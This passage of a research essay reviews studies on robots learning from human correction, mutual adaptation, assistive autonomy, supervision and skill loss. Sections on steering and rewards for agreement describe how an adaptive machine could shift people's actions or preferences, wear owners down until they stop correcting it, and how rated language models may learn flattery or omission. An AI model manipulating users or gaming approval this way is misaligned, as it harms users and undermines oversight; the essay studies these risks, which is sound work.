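The approach works for rules about where things should be, but it can't directly express how hard to squeeze a package. It can also only choose among proposed movements, so knowing the rule doesn't help if they are all bad.

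Spoken coaching also uses words to make corrections easier. π0.7 couldn't do a new air fryer task from a single request, but it completed the task when a person talked it through the steps. The coach supplies the order of the steps, and the model can already carry out each one. Neither method would help much with a robot that lacked the underlying skills. Better pretraining may therefore make each correction more useful, which is a reason not to treat pretraining and human correction as rivals.

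Corrections can also be used in pretraining. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on data from earlier specialised models that had improved through reinforcement learning. They report that π0.7 can operate an espresso machine as well as those models without further training for that task. If a general model learns from earlier robots' corrections, people may not need to make the same corrections again.

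### Can a robot practise recovering without people?

Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XPACE*, produced recovery examples for XPENG's humanoid without anyone correcting the robot. Their simulator generates video of what the robot would see if it made a given movement. From a moment in a successful demonstration, they move the simulated hand off its path for 8 or 16 frames and then bring it back. The software discards examples in which the scene doesn't look right after the hand returns, and joins each of the others to the rest of the original demonstration. The training examples start where the hand is furthest off course, so the robot learns only the return.

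The recovery examples made up 8% of the data in a final training stage that took less than a day. Across three tasks, successes rose from 37 to 52 out of 60 trials (62% to 87%). The success rate for pouring water rose the most, from 50% to 95%. Wei and colleagues didn't test the same amount of extra training without the recovery examples, so some of the gain may have come from the training itself.

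*Dynamics-Guided Action Correction* also reports a large gain without human intervention, from 40% to 81% over seven tasks. This result can't be compared directly with BEE's because the tasks and robots differ, but it is still evidence that a pretrained robot can learn to recover without a person teaching it.

The simulated recoveries spread the training data around the expert's path, which is one of the conditions under which Simchowitz and colleagues' negative result no longer holds. But they cover only mistakes in which the hand is in the wrong place and can go back the way it came. A robot that has missed part of a whiteboard, or has got bread stuck on the edge of a toaster, has to do something new. ROVE used human takeovers and videos of people to teach that kind of recovery to the same model of humanoid.

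XPACE also helps distinguish robots' need for human data from a need for people. Developers often train first on a mixture of human and robot data, then finish with robot data alone. Wei and colleagues compared this with keeping human data in the mixture until the end, starting from the same weights and using the same amount of training. On recordings the models hadn't seen, the error in predicting movements was 8.5% lower than that of a model trained only on robot data if they dropped the human data for the last stage, and 14.0% lower if they kept it. The gap between the two may be partly noise, since they ran each kind of training only once.

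A physical robot trained with all the human data and unlabelled video put a banana in a basket in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 50% without these sources. It also coped better with unfamiliar objects lying around.

This is evidence for continuing to learn from recordings of people. It doesn't support the view that people should keep teaching robots directly, because the people in the recordings never met the robot and no one had to be in the room during the last stage of training. It also doesn't support the view that human data is useful only early in training.

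### Help that is meant to end

The experiments with human takeovers give fairly good evidence that correction helps. With a modest amount of help, robots that had been failing often became much more reliable, provided the software didn't copy everything the operator did. But in most of these systems, the help is meant to make further help unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues treat a lower intervention rate as a better result and switch interventions off for the final test. Yang and colleagues report that takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. They list their reliance on human supervision as a limitation and describe automatic resets as a step towards fully autonomous training.

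This is a reasonable goal for a task like plugging in a charger, which nobody wants to supervise forever. In the earlier cost formula, it moves correction from the hours $h$ that each household spends to the fixed cost $F$ that the developer incurs once. Whether it works depends on how well the lessons transfer. BEE fine-tuned its VLA separately for each task, so if every new kitchen needed another 90 attempts, $h$ would rise again. Bahety and colleagues' results in unseen scenes are encouraging, but they involve only a few tasks.

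However, the intervention rate alone is a poor measure of success. In the phone-charging experiment, the operator intervened 8% of the time with DAgger and 12% with BEE, yet DAgger produced a much worse robot. (The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two methods divided up their training differently.) The rate can also fall because a person has stopped noticing mistakes or given up correcting them.

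The people who gave the corrections were also not much like a robot's future owners. ROVE needs a supervisor and a skilled motion-capture operator, while BEE and ALOE use operators with virtual-reality controls. Bahety and colleagues ask for less. Many people could give a few corrections and explain them aloud, but someone still has to steer the arm when it goes wrong. Coaching π0.7 requires only speech, although the developers then have to turn the coach's commands into training data.

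None of these experiments tested corrections that only a family can give. An operator, a camera or a simulator can tell whether a charger is in its socket or bread is in the toaster. Simulated practice can teach a robot to return its hand to the path in a demonstration, but it can't reveal that the family would have preferred a different path or has since changed its mind.

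## Who adapts to whom when both can learn

A family may change its mind about where the glasses go partly because it has got used to where the robot puts them. When both the robot and the family can learn, their agreement doesn't show which one adapted to the other.

An invented example makes this easier to see. A robot holds out a cup 10 cm higher than its owner reaches for it. In each round, the owner closes a share $a$ of the gap between them and the robot closes a share $b$, so

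$$\text{next gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{gap}.$$

If $a = b = 0.3$, the gap shrinks from 10 cm to 4 cm, then 1.6 cm, then 0.64 cm. It shrinks just as fast if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, but the owner moves farther. The owner moves $10a/(a+b)$ cm in total, which is 5 cm in the first case and 10 cm in the second. If $a = b = 1$, the two swap places at every step, forever.

In this model, every height is equally good. But an owner with a stiff shoulder needs the robot to adjust, while someone who has been lifting badly might benefit from following the robot. Researchers have tested both kinds of adaptation on people, but none of the experiments below used a robot foundation model. The most complex machine was a robotic hand whose policy came from 250 demonstrations. The results are direct evidence of how people adapt to machines, but they only suggest what to expect when the machine is a VLA.

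### How long should a robot disagree?

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot treated one bottle as the better choice, as it might if the other were too heavy. It had to decide whether to follow the joystick or move towards its own choice in case the person switched to that bottle.

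The decision depended on a "bounded-memory" model, which assumes that people react only to the last few steps. If the robot seems to be heading for the other bottle, the person switches to it with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise sticks to their own choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues call $\alpha$ the person's adaptability. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) justifies the short memory with the example of a person who is carrying a table with a robot and has little time to choose each move.

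The robot can't observe $\alpha$, so it has to estimate $\alpha$ from the person's responses. Suppose it starts by giving equal odds to five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the person clearly refuses to switch, the average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and after a second refusal it falls to about 0.17, so the robot has less and less reason to keep trying.

The robot scored 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, but it also lost up to 0.32 points for each step in which it seemed to be heading against the person's wishes. At the maximum penalty, about three steps of disagreement cancelled the better bottle's one-point advantage. Without the penalty, the robot's best strategy would have been to ignore the joystick, since only the robot could move the arm. Someone who carries a table with a robot has more protection, because the table stays where it is if the two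 push in opposite directions with equal force.

The researchers divided 51 people into three groups, and each person did the task three times. When the robot used the bounded-memory model, nine of 16 people steered towards its preferred bottle in the final attempt, and 12 did so at least once. When the robot followed the person, only two of 17 ever changed bottles. People trusted the robot that used the model more than one that always went for its own choice. They did not trust it significantly more or less than the robot that followed them, although groups this small could easily hide a modest difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a similar pattern in table carrying and social navigation, where teams performed better and trust was comparable.

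This is good evidence that a robot can change people's choices without losing their trust, but poor evidence that the change did them any good. The experimenters asked each person which bottle they wanted first, then defined the other one as better, so "team performance" measured how often people gave up their choice.

The adaptation was also only partly mutual. The robot took a refusal as evidence that the person was stubborn, never that its own judgment of the bottles was wrong. In an assistance game, where only the person knows the goal, the robot would treat the same refusal as evidence about which bottle was better. The bounded-memory model suits cases in which the robot knows more than the person, for instance about whether its grip will hold, but it is much less suited to a family's preferences about glasses.

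### Training the wearer and tuning the device

Exoskeletons allow a better test of benefit, because researchers can measure how much energy the wearer uses. *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (Poggensee and Collins, 2021) separated the wearer's learning from the machine's.

Fifteen people who had never used an assistive device walked on a treadmill with a motorised exoskeleton on each ankle. On the first day they tried a generic pattern of assistance, averaged from an earlier group. They then trained on five more days, each beginning with 72 minutes of walking. One of the three groups always received the generic pattern. For the other two, software customised the assistance by adjusting four numbers that set the size and timing of the push. It tried different patterns for two minutes each, ranked them by the energy the wearer used,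 and chose new patterns near the best ones.

In one customised group, the software resumed each day from where it had stopped the day before. In the other, it started over every morning, so the wearers kept meeting unfamiliar patterns. The table gives the energy saved compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. "Training time" is how long wearers took to get within 5% of the energy use at which the group levelled off with generic assistance.

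| What the wearer trained with | Training time | Saving with generic assistance | Saving with customised assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic assistance throughout | 218 minutes | 28% | Not tested |
| Customisation that continued from day to day | 131 minutes | 31% | 39% |
| Customisation that restarted each day | 81 minutes | 18% | 12% |

On the first day, before any training, generic assistance had saved an average of 10%. So in the most successful group, the wearers' learning accounted for about half of the final 39% and customisation for about a quarter, which means that most of the improvement after the first day came from the wearers' learning.

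The group whose software restarted each day levelled off early, but at a much smaller saving. Poggensee and Collins suggest that these wearers may have settled on a cautious way of walking that coped with every pattern but didn't make good use of any. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had so few people, but the result fits the theory that two partners can find it hard to coordinate when both keep changing. When both used generic assistance, a fixed machine did nearly as well as the gradually improving one, though its wearers took longer to learn.

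The person and the machine also learned at different speeds. The software settled on the timing of its push within about 40 minutes, but the best strength kept rising throughout the experiment. Based on the fitted curve, it would have taken roughly 32 hours to level off. This is probably because novices can't use a strong push, so the machine could help more only as its wearer improved.

Many participants disliked the assistance at first and found the generic push too strong, but they later became more comfortable with it. If the device had treated those early complaints as a permanent preference and weakened its push, participants might have lost much of the benefit. This is a problem for the idea that a robot should always adapt to what its user currently wants.

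The time people need to adapt varies between devices. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit assisting the hip*, people carrying a 20 kg load saved 6.2% of their energy in the first session and 10.3% in the fifth, though two 20-minute sessions may have been enough for the full benefit. They still had the improvement when researchers retested them five months later.

Energy use is also an incomplete measure of what is good for a wearer. Poggensee and Collins (2024), in *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users*, found that strong ankle assistance reduced overall effort but made muscles around other joints work harder. They recommend studying this over longer periods to prevent overuse injuries. Software that optimized only for energy use would not account for this risk.

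### When only the person learns

People's own learning can make a robot seem to adapt. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a robotic hand that straps to the forearm. When the wearer moves it near a tool, the hand closes around the tool by itself and announces "grasped" through a headset. A nod then makes it press the tool's trigger, and a shake of the head makes it let go.

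After five to ten minutes of practice, 44 people used the hand for five jobs, including drilling a hole and scooping ice cream. They did the set three times. Their average time fell 23%, from 306.1 seconds in the first trial to 251.3 in the second and 234.8 in the third. About 70% of participants were faster in the third trial than in the first.

The hand did not learn from the participants, so in terms of the cup example, $b$ was zero. The researchers had trained three versions of its policy beforehand and gave each participant a different one in each trial, in varying orders. Koczy and colleagues think people mainly learned where to hold the hand so that it would grasp successfully. Some of the gain could also have come from practice at the jobs, since no group repeated them without the robotic hand.

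People could still improve with more practice. Four who practised for longer got their times down to an average of 58 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for someone using their own hands. One of the four had developed the system, so their average shouldn't be taken as typical. All 44 participants in the main study had two working hands, and someone who needs the device might learn differently.

A team can therefore save more than a minute without changing the robot's policy. If both the person and the robot learn during a study, crediting the robot with the whole improvement could be badly wrong unless the study includes a comparison robot with a fixed policy.

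Research is often unclear about who is learning. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a review of work published before January 2024, found that researchers use the "co" in "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" for both "collaborative" and "mutual". It classified 84% of the studies as involving adaptation by both sides and 6% as one-way. But the review searched for terms such as "mutual adaptation", so the 84% isn't an estimate of how common mutual adaptation is in robotics as a whole. The percentages also seem to be based on 82 papers, while the review gives 77 as the number in its main table. Many of the studies it lists had only a few dozen participants, and some had fewer than ten.

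### Settling on a backwards mouse

Sometimes both sides adapt and end up with a convention that neither would have chosen. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had 12 people move a cursor to targets on a screen. Software rotated their mouse movements by an angle that started out random, so moving the mouse up might send the cursor sideways. The software received no information about where the targets were or whether people had reached them.

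Instead, the software looked for an angle that made people's commands informative. It scored each angle by the mutual information between people's commands and the changes that followed on the screen, the same kind of measure that Losey's group uses to choose a robot's signals to its teacher. The score is high if people use a wide range of commands and each command is closely tied to a particular change on the screen. It is low if confused people try things at random. After each batch of ten attempts, the software calculated the score and chose another angle to test.

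Within half an hour, people were moving the cursor almost straight to the targets. The software had settled on the normal direction for some people and near 180 degrees for others, so that their cursor moved opposite to the mouse. People can learn a fully reversed mouse quite easily, so their commands became consistent and the score rose.

The system was simple, with one adjustable number, and a reversed mouse does no harm if the person can use it. But the score measured how well the person and the software were matched, so it didn't show that the person had to learn to steer backwards.

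A score like this can also undervalue help. Reddy and colleagues applied it to old recordings of a game in which players land a spacecraft. An assistant that prevented crashes scored low because it often overrode the player's commands, even though keeping the craft in the air gave players more influence over where it landed. The score matched real performance only after the researchers measured the player's influence on the end of the game instead of on the next moment.

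### Steering someone who responds sensibly

Nobody designed the machines in these examples to work against the person. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studied what happens when the machine has a goal of its own. In three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people, a participant moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action $h$ and on the machine's action $m$, which the person couldn't see. The machine's goal was to minimise a different quantity.

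In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting $m$ to lower its own cost. When it adjusted slowly, the two ended up near a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own action. Faster adjustment shifted the outcome in the person's favour. A fast machine has already made its best reply by the time the person looks at the bar, so the person can learn to choose actions that lead to a favourable reply.

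In the second, the machine estimated how people responded to its actions and chose the rule that worked best against that response. People adapted to the new rule, and the outcome again became better for them and worse for the machine.

The third machine adjusted the slope of a rule that linked its action to the person's. It tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own costs, and moved towards the slope with the lower cost. After several rounds, the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from the lowest it could have achieved, but people's costs had gone up.

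A simplified example, with different costs from those in the experiment, shows how this can happen. Suppose the person wants $h$ and $m$ both to be 1, and the machine wants both to be 0:

$$c_{\text{person}} = (h-1)^2 + (m-1)^2, \qquad c_{\text{machine}} = h^2 + m^2.$$

The machine commits to a rule, and the person finds the best response by trial and error.

| Machine's rule | Person's best choice of $h$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
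|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $m = -0.5h$ | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| $m = -h$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under the last rule, whenever the person moves $h$ up towards 1, the machine moves $m$ down by the same amount. Trying to get what they want no longer helps the person, so they settle at 0, the value the machine's cost favours. A comparable home robot would move one glass to the upper shelf every time its owner moved one to the lower shelf.

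The person responds sensibly in every row. The machine only has to measure its own cost, so it doesn't need to deceive the person or know what they want. Steering is therefore a worry even with robots that have no detailed model of their owners.

The three experiments also suggest that adaptive machines are neither always good nor always bad for people. Faster adaptation helped people in the first experiment, and a model of their behaviour didn't hurt them in the second. People lost out in the third, when the machine could test how its rule changed their behaviour and keep whatever served its own goal. But the researchers had built the conflict of goals into the game, hidden the machine's actions, and told people which goal to pursue. People who can see a robot at work in their own kitchen might notice the pattern and refuse to go along with it, or switch the robot off.

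### Why a reward for agreement can change the person

People in the bar experiments changed what they did, but their goal stayed the same. In a home, a robot could also change what its owner wants. This can happen if developers reward the robot for agreement, for example by giving it points for each day its owner doesn't correct it.

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to use the lower shelf, which takes longer than using the upper one. The robot loses 0.2 points a day for the extra time if it uses the lower shelf, and one point whenever its owner corrects it. If it keeps using the upper shelf, the owner corrects it once a day for ten days and then gets used to the new arrangement, so the robot loses ten points in total. Using the lower shelf loses it six points over 30 days, but 20 over 100 days. Training that maximised the score over more than 50 days would favour the robot that kept using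 the upper shelf until its owner stopped correcting it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a machine that can permanently change a person's preferences. If the change would raise the person's long-run average satisfaction above any level possible without it, a machine that maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Over a long enough period, the permanent gain outweighs the temporary loss from making the change.

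Having the robot plan less far ahead helps in some cases. A training period of 30 days would remove the incentive in the shelf example, and a system can't learn a ten-day strategy from attempts that last one day. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can create problems too. A site that maximises the next click will recommend clickbait, because the loss of the reader's trust comes later and doesn't count. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. The right horizon therefore depends on whether the system benefits from a particular kind of influence quickly or slowly.

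Today's VLAs usually have fixed weights once they reach a home, so they can't gradually learn that persistence works. People will still adapt to them, as they did to the robotic hand. The greater risk would come from retraining a whole fleet on its owners' reactions. Carroll and colleagues argue that similar pressure already exists in language models, because people rate an answer after reading it, so flattery or leaving out inconvenient information can earn a better rating. A VLA trained on its owners' ratings would have a comparable incentive, but this is an inference from theory and language models, and Carroll and colleagues did not test it on a robot.

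When developers who work with corrections report a falling intervention rate as progress, the rate doesn't affect what the robot learns. If they rewarded the robot for lowering that rate, it could earn the reward by improving or by teaching people that correcting it is useless.

### Whose judgement should count?

If the reward is the problem, developers could try a better one, but Carroll and colleagues found eight candidates inadequate. These candidates differ in whose judgement the system tries to satisfy.

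| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing the person if this makes them easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Their preferences at the start | Can lock them into views they would have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still allow harmful influence |
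| Their current preferences, without altering how these develop | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Their current preferences, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen by the designer | Requires the designer to decide which preferences are correct |
| Every set of preferences the person might have, so that none is worse served than if the system did nothing | May leave inaction as the only option |

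A system that sticks to a person's original wishes may still change them, even though sticking to them looks like the safest choice. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will come to hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, so it changes his preferences and then ignores the new ones.

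The last rule in the table is the most appealing for a household robot, since it permits influence that the person would welcome both before and after. It would rule out wearing an owner down about where the glasses go, because an owner who still wants them on the lower shelf would be better off with a robot that did nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for some machines. The exoskeleton researchers measured energy savings against a switched-off device, whose weight makes walking harder, so the benefit looked larger than it would have in a comparison with ordinary shoes. A powered prosthetic leg that did nothing could cause its wearer to fall.

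A more modest remedy is to penalize the robot for disagreeing with a person, as Nikolaidis and colleagues do, which usually gives a stubborn person the final say. But if designers set the penalty too low, the robot will override people whenever it expects a large enough gain. Koczy and colleagues instead let the wearer of their robotic hand make it let go at any time. That works well against a bad grasp, but an owner who has slowly got used to something the robot does has no particular moment at which to object.

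Chasnov and colleagues suggest choosing the machine's cost function to reflect what is good for the person, such as using less energy to walk, and say it may be necessary to restrict learning algorithms when the goals conflict. This addresses the cause of the problem in their third experiment. It is easiest when something other than the person's approval can be measured, such as energy use, though that misses strain on other muscles. For where the family's glasses go, the family's approval is almost the only measure.

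Carroll and colleagues don't expect to find a perfect rule, but point out that people help each other acceptably without one. A physiotherapist, for instance, may push patients through exercises they dislike because the patients agreed to the treatment beforehand and are usually glad of it afterwards. A robot could likewise ask before it tries to change someone's habits, explain what it expects to happen, and check later whether the person still agrees. The later answer would be weaker evidence than the first, since by then the robot would have had time to influence the person.

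## What people gain and lose when the robot acts alone

A robot that asks before it tries to change someone's habits at least gives that person a say. Under one-directional autonomy, the robot learns nothing from how people react, and it could harm them in at least four ways. It might keep doing things they no longer want. They might lose control over how it does a job. A person supervising it might miss its mistakes. And people might lose skills they no longer practise.

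Researchers have studied some of these gains and losses with users, most often people with paralysis who operate an assistive arm. None of the studies below used a robot foundation model to control the robot, so they are only indirect evidence about VLAs.

### Eating without a caregiver

The best evidence for letting a robot act alone comes from people who can't feed themselves. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments ate with a robot that brought the food to their mouths. It succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure happened because a participant accidentally pressed the stop button. On a five-point scale, participants rated their independence at 4.5 with the robot and 3.25 with their current way of eating. Comfort rose from 2.88 to 4.75.

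In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a robot they developed with two men with quadriplegia. For a long time, one of the men had let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". He died before the team could test the robot in his home, and his friend took over his role.

The friend and five other users each ate a meal with the robot on a university campus. Most rated it above their caregivers for control and independence. However, a typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The user who gave the robot the worst usability score already had a technique for feeding himself.

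For these users, independence mostly means not relying on other people. A robot can make them more independent even if it does nearly all the movement, because a caregiver would otherwise have to help. Someone who could fold their own towels gains less independence from a robot that folds them, though they may be just as glad to have the job done.

### Less effort without more satisfaction

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied whether autonomy, which saves users effort, also makes them happier. Ten people with spinal cord injuries practised picking up and placing objects with a wheelchair-mounted arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. Some controlled the arm manually, and others supervised it while it worked autonomously.

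In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), the autonomous mode and manual control took about the same time by the end. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but users were on average more satisfied with manual control.

*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) discusses the same experiment and suggests a possible reason. People who controlled the arm themselves were about equally satisfied however well they performed, while satisfaction in the autonomous mode depended heavily on the robot's errors. If people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a robot's, a more reliable robot might close the gap, and the experiment would be evidence only against unreliable autonomy.

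*Cyber Human Interaction* also concludes that patients wanted manual control. The study doesn't support this, because each person used only one of the two modes and nobody chose between them. With only ten users, one or two unhappy people could have noticeably changed the averages.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments each try several levels of autonomy while eating pieces of fruit from a robot's fork. In the low-autonomy version, they chose the piece of fruit, the angle at which the fork speared it, the angle at which the fork approached their mouth, and when it approached. Other versions automated one of the last three choices.

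Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had used earlier. Yet their willingness to use the low-autonomy and partly autonomous versions every day did not differ significantly. The same was true of eight more people who watched the versions on video. Removing some of the choices was therefore not an obvious improvement, though there were too few people to show that users like all levels of autonomy equally.

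Even the low-autonomy robot did all the moving, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared making choices with not making them. Their result does not support having users steer the fork themselves. One participant, who had access to a robotic arm with no autonomous features, estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes. A trial in the study took a minute and a half on average.

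### What makes people feel in control?

Collier and colleagues measured the feeling of control directly. They had 24 people, most of them young adults, use a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The software blended each person's command with the robot's own:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the person chose the direction of movement, and at $\alpha = 1$ the robot did. As $\alpha$ rose, the robot took shorter paths, and people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Across all attempts, a stronger feeling of control went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). However, in some attempts with high autonomy, the path was short and the person still rated their feeling of control above the middle of the scale.

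This is clear evidence that autonomy can reduce the feeling of control, but Collier and colleagues warn against applying it directly to disabled people, who may experience control differently. They explain the effect with a theory from cognitive science that people compare what they expected from an action with what happened. By that theory, a robot that moved as its user would have moved should reduce the feeling less. This suggests that learning a person's habits could let a robot do more without making them feel sidelined, though the experiment didn't test a robot that learned.

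A survey of 21 people aged 18 to 34 gives some support to this idea. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to them and asked how much control they would feel they had over each. The table gives ratings estimated from the survey's statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Robot | Who moves it | Predicted feeling of control |
|---|---|---|
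| Remote-controlled by the user | The user | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user's demonstrations | The robot | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The robot | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | A third party | 1.4 |

People expected to feel more in control of an autonomous robot they had taught than of one that a manufacturer had programmed. This is the most encouraging result for advocates of continued teaching, but some of the difference may come from the controller rather than the teaching. The description of the taught robot, unlike that of the manufacturer's, said that users could take over with a controller. The participants also hadn't used any of the robots.

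The professional scored lowest, which matters for companies like 1X that plan to have remote experts supervise robots in homes. If a user trusted the professional, the predicted score rose to 2.6, about the same as for a robot the user had taught.

People's preferences depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants or fetching the mail, they liked the two autonomous robots best. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Task difficulty predicts preferences less consistently. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people wanted the robot to have less autonomy for complex tasks, whereas *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites evidence that people prefer more help with hard tasks.

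### When the right setting changes by dinnertime

A robot can also keep acting on a preference it learned or stored once, after the person's wishes have changed. If it rarely involves the person, they have few chances to tell it about the change.

Participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study preferred to control the robot by voice when they ate alone, but gave higher ratings to a web page on a tablet when they ate with a caregiver and talked. One man said that the voice interface interrupted the conversation. A robot that had learned to use voice control from a week of solitary meals would have annoyed people the first time they ate with a guest.

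Nanavati and colleagues saw such changes at home, where the second of their two co-researchers used the robot for ten meals over five days. He spent some days in a wheelchair and others in bed, so he began each meal by checking whether the arm's saved positions still worked. His goals changed too. He had hoped to eat while he worked, but later decided that eating deserved his attention. (The robot may have helped to cause this, since it needed watching.)

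These studies measured changes in what people wanted, which contribute to the harm, but not the harm itself, because users could change the settings. No one has shown this harm in a robot foundation model either. Most VLAs keep no lasting record of what an individual likes, so they are less likely to act on someone's old preference than on what was common in their training data. The same problem would therefore affect people whose wishes were unusual from the start as well as people whose wishes had changed.

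### Watching a robot that seldom fails

Developers often suggest that a person should supervise an autonomous robot and step in when necessary. But in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and then to take over in the hardest situations with skills they have hardly used. Yang and colleagues' survey paper similarly reports, from later research on aircraft and self-driving cars, that people generally become less aware of what the machine is doing as automation increases.

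There is less evidence from robots, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise a robot arm, and the participants missed a smaller share of its failures when it was more competent.

But the competent robot still failed at a quarter of its attempts, so its supervisors always had something to do. Complacency is a greater worry when failures are rare, and rare failures are hard to study. If the robot had failed once in 1,000 attempts, the 60 people would have encountered about four failures in total, too few to measure how often they missed one.

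Some errors go unnoticed even when people are paying attention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately made their robot wait five seconds after a participant had opened their mouth, and none of the participants noticed. This shows that a supervisor can't correct a mistake that doesn't look like one. It isn't good evidence of complacency, because the delay was harmless and the robot was slow anyway.

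Supervising a robot also takes attention, even when people do it well. The man who used the feeding robot at home could eat while watching television, but not while working. Although the fork moved on its own, he had to watch the robot, so he couldn't read, and he typed by dictation, so he couldn't write while he chewed. Owners can get that time back only when a robot is reliable enough to ignore, but then they are likely to miss its occasional mistakes.

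The claim that people supervising robots become complacent is mostly an inference from other kinds of automation. The studies here don't show complacency with household robots or VLAs, although the reasoning applies to both.

### Skills that nobody practises

People can lose a skill when they stop using it, or never learn it because a machine has removed their chances to practice. The fieldwork that critics of automation cite most readily is about the second problem.

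In *Shadow Learning* (2018), the researcher Matt Beane compared how trainees learned traditional and robotic surgery. He spent two years at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 others. *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports that he observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours.

In traditional open surgery, trainees learn by taking on more and more of the operation. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console, which leaves the trainee much less to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice". Only a minority became competent. Those who did specialised in robotics early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed away from the operating table, and took on difficult work with little supervision.

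The findings come from several hospitals and many hours of observation, so they are good evidence that a robot can keep people from learning a skill in the usual way. But a surgical robot doesn't act alone, since a surgeon controls it throughout. Trainees lost practice because the robot let an expert manage without their help. The study didn't test whether experienced surgeons got worse.

In *Problem Solving*, Beane claims more broadly that intelligent machines tend to move trainees away from opportunities to learn and experts away from hands-on work. Something similar might happen at home. If a robot chops the vegetables, a teenager who would have learned to cook by helping a parent has less reason to be in the kitchen. This is a guess, because Beane studied workplaces.

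Experiments with assistive robots show that people gain skill by operating them. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who controlled the robot manually became faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks. The group using the autonomous mode became more consistent. That consistency is useful, but it is less likely than the manual group's gains to prepare someone to take over when the autonomy fails.

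Users also get less practice at taking over as the robot gets better. Suppose a meal takes 25 bites. If the robot needs help with one bite in five, its user takes over five times per meal. When it needs help with only one in 1,000, the user takes over once in 40 meals, or about once a fortnight, and may have forgotten how by then.

The risk of losing a skill depends on the person. Four of the six people who ate with Nanavati and colleagues' robot on campus, including the man who later used it at home, never fed themselves without it, so they had no self-feeding skill to lose. The other two sometimes fed themselves, and a robot that did everything might weaken that ability. The study didn't measure this, and none of the studies here tested it with a robot foundation model.

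### The cost of being asked

Consulting people more often can give them more control over a robot, but it also gives them more work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' low-autonomy robot needed four choices for every bite, which would be 100 in a 25-bite meal. The fully autonomous version needed only the choice of food. One participant disliked going step by step and wanted to ask for food and have the robot "fly down there" with it. Another suggested that the robot should work alone and ask him what to do only if it failed.

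Answering is also harder for some people than for others. In Nanavati and colleagues' campus study, users who controlled the robot by voice or with a mouth-operated joystick couldn't respond while they were chewing.

A simple rule captures when a question is worth asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the robot's guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of answering. If the robot can use the answer on $n$ occasions, and would otherwise repeat the same mistake each time, then asking pays if

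$$n\,p\,L > c.$$

Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of being wrong if it doesn't ask. If it forgets the answer immediately, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as the annoyance of answering. That might be true of a child's allergy but not of where to leave the mail. If the robot remembers the answer for 100 occasions, each mistake only has to be more than a fifth as bad as that annoyance. So a robot that learns can reasonably ask about much smaller things, as long as the preference lasts.

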